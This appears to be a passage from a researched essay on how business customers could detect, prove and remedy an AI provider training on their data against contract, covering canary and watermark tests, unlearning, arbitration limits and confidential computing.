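South Korea's regulator could punish Scatter Lab because it found out which messages the company had trained on. A customer who suspects a provider of breaking a promise not to train has much less evidence.

Suppose the adhesive plant uses a business workspace whose terms forbid training, and a competitor then fixes the same fault with advice from the same provider's model. To recover its loss, the plant has to show that its notes entered a training set, that they changed the model, and that the change cost the plant money. Only the provider holds the stored conversations, the rules for selecting them and the lists of training files. Only the provider could find out what the notes changed, by training the model again without them. The loss is also hard to prove, because the competitor may have found the answer itself, and the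 provider owes that competitor confidentiality too.

A plant that only wants the provider to stop training on its notes has less to prove. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that the company "may not train models on Customer Content", so training on the notes would break the contract even if the model learned nothing from them.

### What inspectors can see

Many business customers rely on a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over areas such as confidentiality and privacy. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* entitles customers to a copy of its latest audit reports once a year. Anthropic also supplies reports on request, and its data processing addendum lists controls such as encryption, background checks for staff and passwords of at least 16 characters. Such controls keep unauthorised people away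 from customer data, but they would not stop a training team that had authorised access. An auditor could test, for example, whether training jobs can read the storage that holds business conversations, but a customer would have to ask for that.

Customers also have a limited contractual right to audit the provider. OpenAI allows one audit a year, at the customer's expense and only as far as data protection law requires. Where the law permits, it may offer a summary of its own audit reports instead. The right covers only personal data, so the plant could not use it to trace its method. Anthropic requires both sides to agree on the scope and normally allows one audit in twelve months, but waives that interval if there are signs of non-compliance. The customer may use the results only to meet its own regulatory requirements or to confirm compliance with the addendum, so it might not be able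 to use them in a claim for damages.

Regulators have stronger powers. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand documents and enter a company's premises. But it chooses its own cases, and they can take years. The FTC needed more than six years and a court's help to finish its OkCupid investigation.

Data lineage records, which list the source of each training file, could show directly whether a provider trained on a customer's inputs, but the provider writes them. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a developer who did train on a disputed text can construct a plausible training log that leaves it out. Depositing a fingerprint of the log with an outsider before training would prevent later changes, but not a false entry made at the time. Lineage records are therefore most useful for catching an honest provider's mistakes.

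Whistleblowers can expose a dishonest provider. Leaked documents revealed Project Lily, which audit reports had not brought to public attention. But a leak usually exposes a general practice, and few employees would know whether a particular customer's notes were in a particular training run.

### Tests from outside

A membership inference test checks whether a model predicts a text suspiciously well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that such a test cannot prove a model was trained on the text, because nobody can work out how often it would give a false positive. Doing so would require copies of the model trained without the disputed text.

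Researchers often substitute other texts that the model has certainly not seen, such as articles written after its training ended. But the model may find these harder to predict just because they mention newer events. Even well-matched texts can mislead. If half of all models trained without the plant's notes would happen to predict the notes well, but none would predict the comparison texts well, the comparison would suggest a false alarm rate of zero when the true rate is 50%.

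#### Random codes

Zhang and colleagues propose planting a random marker instead. The plant could write down 1,000 nine-digit codes, draw one at random and use only that one in its chats. Later it would measure how probable the model finds each of the 1,000. A model that never trained on the drawn code has no reason to favour it, and only k codes can occupy the top k places, so:

P(drawn code ranks in the top k, without training on it) ≤ k / 1,000

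The chance of a false alarm, in which the drawn code came first even though the model had not been trained on it, would be at most one in a thousand, however the provider had built the model. The plant would need to record the draw with a third party beforehand and give the code to no one else, since the model could otherwise have learned it from another source.

If a customer planted a code in its chats and a later model failed to reproduce it, that would not show that the provider had kept its promise. Wei and colleagues could barely detect passages that their largest model had seen once, so the customer would have to use the code in dozens of chats. The assistant would also have to repeat the code in those chats, because fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to predict replies. Even then, a masking tool might delete the code because it looks like an account number.

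#### Behavioral canaries

Random strings work badly when the provider uses reinforcement learning. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, found that a test based on them scored 0.54, where guessing scores 0.5. The three Google researchers therefore planted a habit. An auditor uploads documents containing a rare trigger, asks for answers with a distinctive feature such as a string of emojis, and gives those answers good ratings. If the provider trains on the documents and ratings together, the model should become slightly more inclined to produce the feature when it sees the trigger. The auditor measures this on new documents:

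score = average of [log P(feature | document with trigger) − log P(feature | same document without it)]

The experiment used 100 small models for each of two tasks, half trained with the documents and half without. Planted examples made up 1% of the training data. On question answering, the test flagged 67% of the models trained on the documents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. On meeting summaries, it flagged 60% of the models trained on the documents. The average effect on question answering was a score of about 0.08, which means the feature became roughly 8% more likely.

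This is the closest published test of a broken promise not to train, but it is still far from usable evidence. If one provider in twenty broke its promise, a test with these error rates would flag about 34 guilty providers and 95 innocent ones out of every thousand, so only about a quarter of those flagged would be guilty. The alarm threshold was set by comparison with 50 compliant models, whereas a customer has only the provider's word that any model is compliant. The compliant models also trained on users' questions and ratings, though not on the documents, so the results do not show how well the method would catch a provider that had promised to use none of these.

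Scale is another obstacle, because the signal disappeared when planted examples fell below 0.1% of the data. To reach 1% of a training set of 31,000 conversations, an auditor needs 310 examples that survive the provider's filters. For a million conversations it needs 10,000, which is feasible for a research institute but too many for a small manufacturer. Even so, an Anthropic customer could treat a suspicious score as a sign of non-compliance that justifies another audit.

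#### Watermarking a whole dataset

*Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to mark a whole dataset by paraphrasing each text with a language model and choosing the version to which a separate scoring model assigns about the same likelihood as the original. The suspect model's predictions are then compared with the scoring model's. The method worked even when the marked text was under 0.001% of the training data. In a training set of 500 billion tokens, 0.001% is five million tokens, or nearly four million words.

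Two other methods check for fine-tuning. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) detects a watermark from the model's answers alone. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) adds a proven limit on false accusations, and its signal persisted when the developer had used only part of the dataset or the text had been lightly edited. Both suit a publisher that can mark its texts before releasing them. To use them on its inputs, a company would have to run everything its staff type through a paraphrasing tool before sending it.

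Heavier rewriting defeats ordinary tests for whether a model was trained on a text. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, trained one model on Wikipedia articles and another on the same articles rewritten in a lyrical style. Five standard tests scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the first model and between 0.52 and 0.60 on the second. The researchers recovered some of the signal by searching through 23 writing styles for the one the developer had probably used. A provider could cause this problem unintentionally. Rewording is among the better ways to hide who wrote a chat, so a provider that rewords conversations for privacy also removes evidence that it trained on them.

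### Undoing a breach

An order to stop training is the easiest remedy to obey but, like deleting the stored conversations, it does not change models already trained on the notes. Anthropic promises to destroy a customer's confidential information on request, apart from backups and copies the law requires it to keep. It is doubtful that this promise covers model weights, since the drafters probably had documents in mind. Deletion can also hurt the customer's case, because the logs may be the only record of whether the provider selected the notes for training. A customer in a dispute should first ask the provider to preserve the logs.

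#### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain text, without retraining it from scratch. Wei and colleagues tried three methods on a model with eight billion weights that had seen a set of book passages and biographies 256 times each. They wanted the model to forget half of them and keep the rest. Every method that removed the targeted half also damaged the model's recall of the other half and its performance on other text. For the plant, this could mean that removing its notes would also weaken what the model had properly learned about adhesives from textbooks.

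Text that a model has unlearned can also come back. To save money, providers often run models in a compressed form that rounds each weight to as few as four bits. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods and found that this compression systematically restored the forgotten content, even in models that had passed a check before compression. This is probably because unlearning changes the weights only slightly and rounding cancels the change. None of the methods achieved thorough forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression at once.

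*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports better results for a newer method, whose forgetting mostly survived four-bit compression on two benchmarks. The model's score for knowledge of the forgotten material did not increase after compression on books, but it rose by about nine points to 29 on news articles.

These experiments all began with a known list of texts to forget, which a provider that has separated chats from accounts may not be able to produce. The plant also could not easily confirm the result, since a model that has unlearned the notes and a model that never memorised them would both fail to reproduce them. At present, the provider can offer unlearning as a precaution, but cannot use it to prove that it has repaired the breach.

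#### Destroying the model, and fines

Destroying the model would remove what it learned, and the FTC has ordered this for smaller systems. Destroying a leading language model would cost far more than one customer's loss, and an arbitrator deciding a single contract dispute would be very unlikely to order it. The threat is still a useful deterrent when it comes from a regulator acting for millions of people.

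Fines deter only if they are large compared with revenue. The GDPR allows up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches, or €20 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €400 million, whereas a fine of €15 million, the amount Italy imposed on OpenAI, would equal about 13 hours' revenue. OpenAI objected that the Italian fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the period concerned. The objection is reasonable as a point about proportion, but worldwide turnover is the better measure because training on Italians' data improves a product sold everywhere. Fines go to the state, so the customer would still have to claim its own loss.

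### What a small business could recover

Business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have generally agreed to settle disputes by arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Both companies' terms rule out class actions. OpenAI's terms give the parties up to 60 days to try to agree, after which whoever starts the arbitration pays the filing fees. These OpenAI clauses come from the May 2025 text. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas 2026), and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* still lists binding arbitration and a cap on liability equal to twelve months' payments.

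OpenAI generally excludes liability for lost profits but makes an exception for breaches of confidentiality. Training on customer content would probably count as such a breach, since OpenAI may use confidential information only to carry out the agreement. OpenAI's liability cap still applies to those profits unless the company acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic excludes lost profits altogether and exempts only its indemnities from its cap.

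In a hypothetical case, the plant pays $30 a month for each of 40 employees, or $14,400 a year. It loses $600,000 in profit after the provider trains on its method, and would spend $60,000 on lawyers and a technical expert.

| | OpenAI, careless breach | OpenAI, wilful breach | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost profits | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| Cap | $14,400 | None | $14,400 |
| Most the plant could recover | $14,400 | $600,000 | $14,400, for direct losses only |
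| Result after costs | Loses $45,600 | Gains $540,000 | Loses at least $45,600 |

The plant would lose money by suing a careless provider, even if it were certain to win. Suing for wilful breach makes sense if the chance of success is above 10%, but the plant would have to prove what the provider's staff knew as well as what they did. California law, which governs Anthropic's contract outside Europe, restricts contract terms that limit liability for deliberate injury, so Anthropic's cap might not apply to a wilful breach either.

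One of OpenAI's procedural rules could help small customers. If at least 25 of them bring similar claims through the same lawyers, the arbitration service hears the claims in batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees. If fifty companies shared the plant's $60,000 costs, each would pay $1,200, and a capped award of $14,400 would be worth pursuing. But the companies would first have to discover that they had similar claims.

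A customer that wants a court order rather than money has more options. Anthropic's terms let either side seek one. OpenAI's terms allow court orders to stop intellectual property infringement, and since the agreement counts trade secrets as intellectual property rights, the plant could argue that the provision covers its method.

Individuals can claim even less. Someone who pays OpenAI $20 a month for a personal account could recover at most $240 and could not claim lost profits. OpenAI lets individuals opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account, but doing so does not raise the cap.

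### Arrangements that need less trust

Because a breach is hard to prove and harder to repair, some customers would do better to limit what the provider can see or keep.

| Arrangement | What the customer must still trust | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | That the provider really deletes each request, and that no exception applies | Provider's approval; loss of features that need storage |
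| Customer-held storage | That the provider keeps no copy while it processes the text | Running and securing the storage |
| Confidential computing | The chip maker, and whoever checked the software | Specialised hardware, some loss of speed, a narrower choice of services |
| A model the customer runs | Its own staff and equipment, and the developer of the model | Hardware, skilled staff and usually a less capable model |

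Zero retention replaces a promise not to train on customer text with a promise not to keep it, and outsiders can check neither. It still reduces the risk of accidental training, because deleted text cannot end up in a later training dataset. Customer-held storage has the same benefit, but the provider's computers must still process the text to answer.

Confidential computing gives the customer evidence of what happens to the text, which none of the audits do. The provider runs the model inside a protected part of a chip that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's operator cannot read it. Before sending anything, the customer's software requests a signed fingerprint of the program the chip is running, and it sends the text only if the fingerprint matches that of a published version. But the fingerprint only identifies the program, so somebody competent has to have read the code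 and confirmed that it saves nothing. Researchers have also found ways to get information out of protected chips. Providers object that they cannot look for misuse in conversations they cannot read, unless the protected program does the checking.

If the plant downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the provider receives nothing to train on. For a workshop of 40 people, the equipment and the person to maintain it could easily cost more than the subscription. If the plant rents the computers instead, it has to trust the company that owns them. It might reasonably use a local model for its failure records and a commercial one for everything else, provided its staff remember which model to use for which task.

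### Reputation and large contracts

Providers can reply that their customers give them enough reason to keep the promise, even if nobody can check it. Business customers pay for confidentiality, and proof that a provider had trained on their documents would drive many of them away, while the experiments on user feedback suggest a modest gain from the data. Large buyers can also negotiate stronger promises. In its terms for US government buyers, OpenAI promises not to train any models on customer content, except for the customer's own benefit, and not to use that content "otherwise for commercial advantage". This is wider than the promise in its 2025 public agreement. If a provider uses a single system to keep all business conversations out of training, small customers get the same protection without negotiating for it.

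This is a good reason to think that providers don't deliberately train on business customers' data. But a company's reputation suffers only if someone finds out, and the best outside test misses a third of offenders even when one example in a hundred is planted. Chen and colleagues also point out that documents make the training signal stronger, so the temptation to train on them grows as customers upload more.

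Reputation is a weaker safeguard against mistakes, such as a wrongly labelled dataset or a sharing setting left on. The provider may not know about them. In the mathematicians' dispute, OpenAI firmly denied the accusation only after it had reached the newspapers. An ordinary customer with the same question would probably not get an internal review.
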